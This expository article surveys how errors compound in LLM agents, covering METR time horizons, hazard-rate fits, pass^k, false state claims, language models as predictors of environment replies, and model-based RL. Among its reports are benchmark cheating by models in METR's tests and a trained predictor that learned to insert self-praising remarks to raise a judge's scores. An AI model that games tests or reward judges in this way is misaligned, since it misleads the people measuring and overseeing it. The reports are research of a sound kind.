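The table counts a task as a success if the agent is on track at the last step.

| Agent | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
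|---|---|---|
| 1% errors, no recovery | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% errors, all recoverable | 95% | 95% |
| 1% errors, one in ten permanent | 87% | 37% |
| 2% errors, one in a hundred permanent | 89% | 76% |

Recoverable errors lower the success rate by a few percentage points, regardless of the task's length. The original formula still applies to permanent errors, with their rate in place of ε. The agent in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one above it but completes twice as many of the longest tasks. The share of errors that are permanent can therefore matter more than the raw error rate.

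When a model only writes text, it can retract a wrong sentence later, so hardly anything is permanent until it writes the end marker. An agent can make a permanent mistake early in a task, for example by running a command that deletes the only copy of a file.

### Three ways for errors to add up

Errors can accumulate through independent slips, through the agent's own mistaken text, or through damage to the environment. Suppose an agent changing a customer's address mistypes the house number, which is a slip. It writes "address updated" in its notes and later skips a check because of that line, so its own text has caused a second error. Meanwhile, the warehouse ships a parcel to the wrong house, which is damage to the environment that correcting the notes won't undo.

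Only the damage requires external dynamics, since slips and misleading notes also occur when a model works through a long calculation by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long runs, similarly treats dependent errors and persistent state as separate challenges.

### Do models recover in plain text?

Language models must recover from their own errors fairly often. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before its final answer. If it is right half the time, and each token has the same independent chance of containing a fatal error, it makes only one fatal error in about 29,000 tokens on average. Yet such transcripts often contain false starts that the model later notices and abandons, so most wrong tokens can't be fatal.

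Mistakes in a model's history make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* demonstrates this with a task that has no external environment. The model gets a table that assigns a number to each word, and in every turn it adds the numbers for a few new words to a running total. The researchers scored each update separately, so a total that was wrong only because of an earlier mistake didn't count as a new one. They put varying shares of wrong answers into the model's history. The model made more new mistakes when its history contained more wrong answers, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the effect.

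In Gemma3 12B, a model that doesn't reason at length, asking the model to check its earlier work didn't fully solve the problem, and taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a great deal, because in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs. That is rarely true of an agent's last few turns.

Deleting mistaken text can also work in a less artificial setting. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents scheduled a meeting on a shared message board, where adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant was traveling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the same agent again. When the agent saw the complete conversation, 58% of the answers were still false, compared with 2% after the researchers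 removed selected messages that repeated the claim. This isn't quite self-conditioning, because other agents had written the false text. But the participant's schedule hadn't changed between the two tests, so the text alone was sustaining the false belief.

A long history can hurt an agent's performance even if nothing in it is wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes tests in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks inside a longer history, although the relevant information was still in the context. The agents mostly failed by losing track of the goal or repeating themselves. The review also reports a "no-recovery bottleneck" in long reasoning, meaning that most systems have limited ability to notice a wrong intermediate result and go back after committing to it.

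Real models recover from many errors, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But errors and long histories also raise their error rate, which makes the formula too optimistic.

### How long are the tasks that agents can complete?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results to estimate its probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

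*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating has made recent time-horizon estimates even harder to interpret. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

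In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Models were weaker at tasks that require judgment, such as designing a useful evaluation.

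The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 if the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks were systematically off.

Rapid growth is still compatible with the compounding argument. If an agent with error rate ε per step completes an H-step task with probability (1 − ε)^H, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of the tasks it completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The "illusion" in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* is that small improvements per step can look unimpressive on short tests even though they greatly extend the tasks a model can finish.

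Time horizons measure human working time, not the number of steps an agent takes, and METR notes that agents typically take fewer actions than people do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. It should have risen if each extra minute of human work added an equal chance of failure.

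Agents may perform much worse on real work than METR's measurements suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task-length estimates based on those measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Internal work is less predictable than METR's tasks, but it is also messier and harder to check, so the gap can't be attributed to unknown dynamics.

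### From a half-life to a declining hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. Success then declines with task length in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks and a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, another version of the essay, offers the rationale that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. This is the simple formula with minutes in place of steps.

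Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by adding a parameter k, which turns the curve into a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the hazard (the risk of failing in the next minute, given success so far) declines as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. The differences are large away from the 50% point. For a half-life of one hour, the formula gives

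| k | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent, by Ord's reading) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

These results persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concludes that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones. High reliability may therefore be a long way off. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, the longest task it has a 99% chance of completing would take a human about 10 minutes if k is 1, but only 37 seconds if k is 0.6. This is uncertain, however, because METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

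Hamilton reads the declining hazard as a sign that agents recover from problems as they go, but a mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce it. Suppose agents never recover, and their half-life is eight hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Among runs that haven't yet failed, the risk of failure is 42% in the first hour, 23% in the second and 9% in the fifth. The hazard declines because most runs on hard tasks fail early, leaving mainly those on easy tasks. METR's data can't rule this out, since they record whether each run succeeded and not when it went wrong.

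### Repeating the same task

Repeated trials help to distinguish bad luck from tasks that an agent simply can't do. τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and edits a company's database, introduced a score for this purpose called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. (This k has nothing to do with Hamilton's.) If p is the agent's success rate on one task, then

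pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. The first has a 60% chance on every task, as it would if its errors were independent, so its pass^4 (the chance of solving a task in all four attempts) is 0.6⁴, or 13%. The second always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^4 is 60%.

METR estimates that GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third. If its chance of failing were constant throughout a task, six attempts at a task of this length would all have the same outcome only 3% to 7% of the time. Much of what looks like compounding therefore comes from longer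 tasks being more likely to contain something the agent can't do. Results varied on the remaining third, where slips could still matter.

We can't tell from an average score which pattern applies. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent with 235 billion parameters had a pass^1 of 39% on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. That score is consistent with a pass^4 anywhere from 2% to 39%.

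### When an agent is wrong about its environment

An agent that tells a door to open may wrongly assume that it opened and plan its next moves accordingly. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) studied such false state claims in planning tasks where each item has a status, such as pending or completed. Before each action, the agent predicts the resulting statuses, and the researchers compare its prediction with the actual statuses. They count a step as an error if the agent predicts a wrong status or takes an invalid action.

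The error rate of an agent that revised its plan after each step rose from 24.0% at step 1 to 29.2% at step 5 and 39.3% at step 10. The agent made about 3.1 errors over ten steps, whereas it would have made 2.4 at the initial rate. Song and Cai then added a small network, trained on real transitions, that predicts the result of each possible action and flags disagreements with the agent. This reduced errors to 1.3 and raised task success from 66.8% to 83.8%.

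These figures come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, including its false predictions. The rise in errors therefore depends partly on how the researchers built the program. When the real model did the tasks, it predicted 17.6% of statuses wrongly but still completed every task. In another live test, on finding paths through a database of facts, it predicted 88.8% of statuses wrongly and succeeded 83.3% of the time.

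False claims did little harm in the live runs, presumably because the agent saw the true state after every action. An agent that wrongly believes a door is open will find out if the next observation includes the door. In most real environments, observations leave out most of the state, so a false belief can last until something forces the agent to check. *World Model Science* (2026) found that agents can keep taking locally valid actions after their picture of the world has become wrong. In GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, this gap between valid actions and an accurate picture was largest at intermediate conclusions. An agent may misread a figure at the start and then perform every remaining calculation on it correctly.

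An agent can also use the environment to correct its errors. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) let agents look up the true value of a chosen part of the state before continuing. This made the agents' final picture of the world substantially more accurate in three controlled environments. A model writing a proof from memory has nothing comparable to consult, so access to an external environment can make recovery easier as well as harder.

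### Sudden failure as there is more to track

Errors can increase abruptly as tasks get harder. For *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built three simulated environments in which they could vary how many things the agent had to track. In one, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. At each step, one call to the model chooses an action based on a written summary of the world, and another updates the summary. A further call checks the action but can't change it. The simulator records the true state, so the researchers can compare it with the summary.

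Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,600 object-moving tasks of up to 40 steps. It succeeded every time with five rooms, containers and objects to track, less often with 10, and never with 20 or more. A finer scan put the drop at about 14, and the same method put it at about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o-mini.

Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors would produce a smoother decline, and that the agents instead reached the limit of what they could track. But compounding can also produce a steep drop. If doubling a puzzle's size raises the error rate per step from 0.5% to 5%, success over 40 steps falls from 82% to 13%. Song and Cai also chose the object-moving environment for their main tests partly because it had shown large drops in a pilot study.

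Near the drop, the summary usually became unreliable before the agent took its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The summary became unreliable first in 71% to 78% of the failed runs, depending on the model and environment, while the invalid action came first in at most 3%. With Haiku in the object-moving tasks, average agreement between the summary and the true state was 84% three steps before the first invalid action and 39% when it occurred.

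This suggests that the agents' own mistaken text led to the bad actions. The design makes errors likely to appear in the text first, because the call that chooses an action relies on the summary. Even so, the summaries are worth monitoring, since an observer who knows the true state could stop the agent before it acts on a false summary.

### Errors that stay in the environment

Few of these experiments isolate damage to the environment. In the table, "mixed in" means that a cause may affect the results but the study can't separate it from the others.

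| Evidence | Independent slips | Mistaken text | Damage to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons, and the hazard curves that Hamilton fitted to them | Mixed in | Mixed in | Mixed in |
| *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* | Detected | Detected | Absent |
| *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* | Mixed in | Detected, but other agents wrote it | Absent |
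| Song and Cai on false state claims | Mixed in | Mixed in | Mixed in |
| Song and Cai on sudden failure | Mixed in | Suggested by the order of events | Mixed in |
| Ganz and colleagues on handing over a repair | Mixed in | Detected | Detected |

In the handover experiment, the strong model succeeded less often when it inherited a weak model's edited files, even without the transcript. The drop roughly measures the damage the weak model had done to the files, minus the value of any useful work.

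External dynamics can also amplify differences too small to count as mistakes. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate a simulated walking robot. From one training update to the next, the networks matched the robot's individual actions almost equally well, but their total reward over 1,000 steps varied widely, even though the simulator was deterministic and demonstrations were plentiful. Averaging the network's weights over training removed most of this variation without giving the network any knowledge of the dynamics. Shell commands are less sensitive than a robot's balance, since small differences in wording usually have no effect. The paper's experiments with text are also preliminary.

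If permanent errors matter most on long tasks, one remedy is a gate that blocks them before they reach the environment. The gate can do this only if its own record of the task is right. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested a gate that tracks the state of the task and refuses actions that break the airline's policy. It raised the 235-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54 but made no difference to a smaller agent that rarely broke the policy. In a different test, where the agent had to recognize a cue before acting, the smaller agent did worse with a gate that enforced its own judgment of the cue than with a plain transcript.

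Deleting mistaken text from the transcript is easier, but it doesn't repair the environment. Pakhomov and colleagues found with databases that a mismatch between the transcript and the environment can itself lower an agent's success rate. For example, an agent that has issued a mistaken refund needs a record of it to ask for the money back.

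## How well can language models predict what an environment will do?

Language models train on text that includes terminal sessions, error messages and software manuals, so they can often guess how an environment will respond to an action before they take it. A model that could predict every reply would in practice know the environment's dynamics, even without being given the rules. Models predict the form of most replies well, but they do much worse with contents that depend on data they haven't seen, and training can't fully fix that.

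### Measuring a prediction

A language model serves as a world model when it writes a prediction of the environment's reply to a new command, given a description of the environment and the history of commands and replies. In the earlier notation, it estimates P(o | h, a).

One-step accuracy measures how well this prediction matches the real reply when the model is given a real history. The strictest version, exact match, counts any difference in wording as an error. More lenient measures can miss serious mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Word to World* that a standard score for how similar two texts are in meaning could stay high when the predicted reply named the wrong item or invented a tool's output.

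Rollout consistency covers a whole task. An agent works with the predictor in place of the environment, so each predicted reply becomes part of the history for the next one. The researchers then send the agent's commands to the real environment and compute

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed commands / agent's success rate in the real environment

GPT-4o completed 58.0% of household tasks when acting directly in ALFWorld. It also attempted tasks with a fine-tuned model predicting the environment's responses. When those command sequences were replayed in the real ALFWorld, 57.4% succeeded, which is 0.99 times the direct success rate.

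Replaying an agent's commands in the real environment shows whether plans that worked inside the predictor also work there. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld adventure inside the predictor, but only 69.4% of its command sequences worked in the real game. Replay is a harsh test because the agent can't adjust when the game's response differs from the predicted one.

In an early test in 2024, Wang, Todd and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models such as GPT-4 were unreliable at simulating text games, according to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

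### Prompting and fine-tuning

Li, Wang and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned predictors in five text environments. ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld follow fixed rules. WebShop is more open-ended and has data on over a million product attributes. StableToolBench covers more than 10,000 software tools, one call at a time.

The researchers recorded GPT-4o acting in the first four environments, including its failures, and used 160,000 public examples of tool calls for the fifth. They then fine-tuned small models on this data to predict each reply from the environment. The table gives exact-match accuracy for the prompted model that was strongest in most of the tests and for one of the fine-tuned models.

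| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

These figures probably understate what the prompted models can predict. Without examples, GPT-5 matched only 13.1% of ScienceWorld's replies, fewer than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini (40.7%). With three examples, it matched 49.4%. Three examples can't convey much chemistry, so GPT-5 presumably improved because they showed how the game phrases its replies. The benefit of adding examples levels off. GPT-4o's accuracy in TextWorld rose from 7.9% with none to 42.2% with ten, and was about the same with 50. All the prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

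The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld depended on giving the predictor each game's starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. For one kitchen, the predictor's prompt lists a mug inside a closed cabinet, whereas the agent's prompt lists only the cabinets. TextWorld also follows fixed rules, but its predictor had no such list and reached only 70.6%. Hidden state could explain part of the gap, but TextWorld can also describe the same situation in several ways, and exact match counts a correct prediction as an error if its wording differs.

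More data and larger models helped most in the open-ended environments. Accuracy in the three rule-based environments leveled off at about 20,000 trajectories, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters already captured most of the rules. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 trajectories, and on StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 examples.

### From single steps to whole tasks

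Averaged over seven agents, the fine-tuned Qwen model's consistency ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 on WebShop. The TextWorld ratio is surprisingly high, since the model's one-step accuracy there was only 70.6%. At that accuracy, only 3% of ten-step plans would succeed if every mismatch ruined the plan. Most of the mismatches must therefore have been harmless, such as differences in wording.

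In ALFWorld, the ratio was also 0.96 in kinds of room or layout that the predictor had never seen. Its prompt listed what each room contained, so this result shows that it had learned the rules of the household, but is little evidence of whether it could guess what a room contained.

WebShop provides the clearest evidence about hidden state. The predictor has to make up search results because it has no access to the store's catalog. Starting the rollouts with real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%. The predictor was the same, so it must already have modeled how the website works well enough but lacked the list of products.

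Some of its other errors were unrelated to the catalog. The researchers estimate that in roughly 10% of cases it cut off the list of available actions after the opening bracket, which left the agent with nothing to click. In about 5%, long rollouts degenerated into repeated text.

Predictors also suffer from covariate shift, because one trained on a competent agent's runs has seen few of the states that a weaker agent reaches. When the predictor was trained on 4,000 ScienceWorld trajectories from GPT-4o, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. Training on 1,000 trajectories from each of four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised it to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds at these tasks, so this improvement amounts to about eight of 200 games. The average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for four agents that supplied no training data and barely changed for the four that did.

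Predictions of this quality can help agents. Checking out on WebShop ends the task, so agents in *From Word to World* simulated the purchase first and continued shopping if the predictor expected it to fail. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 5.5 percentage points, to 34.9%. More checks didn't always help. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4-turbo gained 15.6 points with up to two checks but only 7.9 with up to 50. The paper also reports a 15% gain on ScienceWorld from training an agent to predict replies before it learned to act.

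### One tool call

A prediction can be right in some respects and wrong in others, as one call from StableToolBench shows. The tool returns SWIFT codes, which identify banks in international payments, and the request gives the country code "JP", for Japan. The predictor has the tool's documentation but no access to its database.

| Part of the reply | Real reply | Predicted reply | What a correct prediction needs |
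|---|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | An empty error field, then the data | The same | Experience with such tools |
| Fields in each entry | Country, code, bank | The same | Experience with such tools |
| Country | JP | JP | The request itself |
| Form of the code | AEONJPJ1XXX | 01234567 | The public rules for SWIFT codes |
| Banks listed | ABN AMRO Clearing Tokyo, ACE Securities, ADEKA Corporation and others | Mukamal Bank, Nippon Bank and others | The contents of the database |

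The predictor got the structure right, which is the part most like its training examples. The SWIFT codes it predicted are impossible because a SWIFT code has letters for the bank and the country, such as "AEON" and "JP" for AEON Bank. More training or a larger model could fix this, since the format is public.

A better model might also name real Japanese banks, but it could not infer that this database lists ADEKA, a chemical company, third. To get the whole reply right, it would need to have memorized the database or be able to look at it. Exact match scores the prediction as a complete failure, which is fair if the agent needs to make a payment. The prediction would still be quite useful to an agent that only needs to write code to read the reply.

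### Errors that training can and can't remove

Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of four closed drawers, and the agent opens one. The best prediction is that the drawer is empty, which is right 75% of the time. If the mug's position is random in every game, a predictor can't do better however many games it trains on, unless its prompt includes the mug's position, in which case it can be right every time.

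The same distinction applies to the average loss when a model trains on replies, which is a sum of three parts:

loss = excess loss + information in the hidden state + randomness

The excess loss is the gap between the model's probabilities and the best ones available from the history. Training reduces it as the model learns the environment's rules and which contents are typical. The information in the hidden state is how much easier the reply would be to predict if the model could see everything, and the model can remove this part of the loss only by looking at the environment. The randomness would remain even if the model could see everything. In the mug example, the best predictor has an average loss of 0.81 bits, all of it due to hidden state.

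The table applies this to common parts of an environment.

| Part of the environment | Can training make it predictable? |
|---|---|
| Page layouts and error formats | Yes, for familiar software |
| What a program does with inputs the model can see | Mostly, but some computations are too long to do without running them |
| Effects of the agent's own earlier commands | Yes, if the model keeps track of them |
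| Existing files and database contents | No; it can only learn what is typical |
| Current prices and stock | No; past values become outdated |
| Other users' actions | Only their general habits |
| Random numbers, process IDs and exact timings | Only their format and plausible range |

Language models can't in practice predict the results of long computations, such as cryptographic hashes, even when nothing is hidden from them. But if such a computation is harmless, an agent can run it without acting on the environment it is trying to predict.

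### Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained one predictor for seven kinds of environment: web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for language models. For phones, websites and desktops, the predictor reads and writes text descriptions of the screen.

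Training used more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages. In the first, the model learned to continue recorded interactions and specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. When a reply mostly echoed the command, the researchers kept only 5% of its tokens in the loss, since these replies teach little about the environment. In the second stage, the model learned from 7,094 selected examples to reason about a command's effects before predicting the reply. The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which a second language model scored each prediction against the real reply for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Automatic checks supplied a tenth of the reward. They were partly meant to prevent cheating, because the model had learned to raise its scores by including remarks in its predictions about how well everything had gone.

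The researchers tested the result on 2,170 real interactions, using the same five criteria. They also ran rule-based checks on whether a predictor follows instructions, reproduces errors and keeps track of earlier changes.

| Predictor | Average score from the judge (0–100) | Rule-based checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.7 | 67.1% |
| The same base model without this training | 54.7 | 60.0% |
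| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0 | 67.6% |

Both tests suggest that the training worked. The evidence that Qwen-AgentWorld predicts better than the frontier models of mid-2026 is much weaker. Qwen-AgentWorld leads GPT-5.4 by only half a point on the judge's score, after reinforcement learning on the same five criteria the judge uses, and it ranks fourth on the rule-based checks.

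A predictor can also score well with the judge and still be wrong about what is on a particular computer, so the score isn't the percentage of correct replies. The judge requires an exact match only for content that follows from what the predictor has seen, such as the output of a file the agent has just written. For files and software that were already there, a plausible answer is enough, and timestamps and process IDs need only the right format and range. This is a sensible way to grade a simulator because it doesn't penalize the predictor for state it couldn't see.

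Even with this allowance, the scores were lowest where predictions depend most on outside facts. The best score on web search was 37.8, compared with 68.5 on software engineering and 70.1 on MCP tools. Factual accuracy was also the weakest of the five criteria throughout reinforcement learning on the smaller, 35-billion-parameter model, although it improved more in relative terms than the others. (The judge's instructions differ between environments, so comparisons between them are rough.)

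Predictions can be very precise when the context contains the necessary information. In one test, the model had to predict the output of a command that counts the bytes in a short file it had seen several turns earlier. It counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and correctly predicted 53. In another, it inferred from a missing program that a server had never started, so a request to the server would return nothing and the next program would fail with a particular error message.

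Some of this skill carries over between environments. Reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised the score on terminals by 14.2 points and the scores on web search, software engineering and MCP tools by 11.8, 11.5 and 5.0. The researchers attribute this to general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may also have been learning what the judge rewards.

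Agents working on Terminal-Bench tasks sometimes state in their reasoning what they expect a command to do. Zuo and colleagues compared these predictions with the real replies, without using the judge's five criteria. The predictions were right 69.9% of the time before the agent was trained to predict replies and 78.3% afterward. These figures cover only the turns in which the agent made an explicit prediction, and those turns may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

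### Keeping track and looking things up

Agents create some of the hidden state themselves. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt`. The command may print nothing, but if the agent tries to read the file many turns later, the terminal should report that it doesn't exist. The history contains all the information needed to predict this, but the terminal's earlier replies don't show the deletion. The predictor has to infer the change when it happens and remember it.

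To make this easier, Long and colleagues gave a language model a separate record of the environment's state, which it updates after every command, and a reference book compiled from recordings of earlier sessions. The recordings can show how a terminal displays a file, but not which files exist in a new session, so the system treats anything missing from the state record as unknown. Without further training, the model's predictions improved on all five criteria compared with ordinary prompting.

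Keeping a record doesn't help with data that existed before the agent started. A company's workspace may contain millions of files and database entries, far too many to put in a prompt. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), the predictor can look up data with up to six read-only requests to the real environment before predicting a command's effect. It can also run short programs to assemble the predicted reply, which avoids copying errors in long documents.

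The order of the lookups matters. To predict whether a refund will go through, for example, the model may need a customer's record to find the account, the account to find the policy, and the policy to find an exception. If finding the answer takes D successive lookups, each pointing to one of K possible items, a predictor that chooses each lookup after seeing the last needs at most D + 1 reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least

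(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D

Here δ is the acceptable error rate and β is the length of the answer in bits. With three lookups with ten possibilities each, a 10% error rate and a 100-bit answer, this comes to 4 reads compared with 890.

The researchers measured prediction accuracy indirectly. They had an agent carry out a task using only predicted replies, then tested its commands in the real environment. The table gives success rates for a single attempt. The predictor in the middle column uses the version of Qwen3.5-35B that Zuo and colleagues trained, and the other two use Qwen3.5-35B itself.

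| Task | Prompted with a description of the environment | Trained as a predictor (Qwen-AgentWorld-35B) | Able to look things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (τ-bench) | 36.0% | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 7.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Everyday apps, easiest level (AppWorld) | 17.1% | 17.8% | 40.3% |
| Everyday apps, hardest level (AppWorld) | 1.6% | 7.4% | 13.6% |
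| Office work in one application (OfficeBench) | 11.8% | 60.2% | 61.3% |

Training and lookups worked about equally well for office work in one application. In retail, where the agent needs details of particular customers' orders, lookups worked much better. This fits the distinction between learning an environment's rules and seeing its contents. However, the predictor with lookups could also run programs, and removing that ability lowered success rates. The researchers didn't test a trained predictor with the same access, so it's unclear how much the two approaches add to each other.

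Part of the gain may also come from cases where the predictor doesn't have to predict. If the agent's next command only reads a customer's record, the predictor can read the same record and return it. Prediction becomes necessary when a command would change something. A lookup shows only the current state of the environment, and another user could buy the last item in stock between the lookup and the agent's order.

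## Does planning or training inside a learned model make agents better?

An agent that can predict how an environment will respond can test actions without executing them. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent records what its actions do in the real environment, fits a model of the dynamics to those records, and then plans or trains in the model. In planning, the agent simulates possible actions before each real one and takes the one that seems to lead to the best result. In training, it completes many simulated runs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy as if they were real. Model-free methods learn only from real runs.

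### How errors grow in a simulated run

The simulation lemma bounds the gap between a model's predicted return, the total reward over a run, and the real return. If the model's one-step error is at most ε in total variation, a measure of the distance between probability distributions, we can pair a simulated step with a real one so that both lead to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose we run the same policy in the model and in the environment for H steps, from the same starting state, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

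1. The expected reward at step 1 is the same in both runs, because no transition has happened yet.
2. Each transition separates the runs with probability at most ε. By step t, after t − 1 transitions, they have separated with probability at most (t − 1)ε.
3. Separated runs can differ by a full point at every later step, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most (t − 1)ε.

Adding up the steps gives

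|predicted return − real return| ≤ ε × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.02, the prediction can be wrong by up to 8.7 points out of 30 for a 30-step run, but by at most 0.06 out of 3 for a 3-step run. If only the last step carries a reward, as in many pass-or-fail tasks, the error is at most (H − 1)ε, or 0.58 for 30 steps. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step could therefore predict a 78% chance of success for a plan whose actual chance is 20%.

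This is almost the same sum as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for behavior cloning, with the model's mistakes in place of the student's. It is just as pessimistic, because it assumes that every mistake matters and that the runs never come back together once they diverge. The bound would be useless for the fine-tuned TextWorld predictor, for example, yet plans made with that predictor succeeded almost as often as agents acting in the real game.

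### Short rollouts from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) kept simulated runs short even when the task was long. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), acts in the real environment and fits a model to everything it has recorded. It then picks recorded states at random, simulates a few steps from each with the current policy, and trains the policy on those steps. The simulated runs are called branched rollouts because each starts from a state in a real run.

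Ten 3-step rollouts contain as many simulated steps as one 30-step rollout. With ε = 0.02, the errors in the short rollouts add up to at most 0.6 points, compared with 8.7 for the long one. The policy can still learn about late parts of the task, because some rollouts start there. MBPO needed less real data than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best model-free ones.

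Janner and colleagues first derived a bound under which the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model at all. They had assumed that the model would get much worse whenever the policy changed and reached new states. When they measured this effect, they found that it shrank as the model trained on more data. With the measured effect in the bound, short rollouts became worthwhile if the model was accurate enough.

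Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, policy training accounts only for the states where rollouts begin and not for what follows. MBPO also learns to estimate the long-run reward from each state, which helps it account for what happens after a rollout ends. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to where the model appears accurate.

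### When a policy exploits the model's mistakes

The simulation lemma applies to a fixed policy, but planning and training both search for actions with a high predicted reward. The search favors actions that the model overrates. Suppose an agent has 100 candidate commands that would all fail, and the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly predicting success for each one. An agent that picks at random chooses a command with a predicted success 2% of the time, while an agent that searches all 100 for a predicted success finds one 87% of the time.

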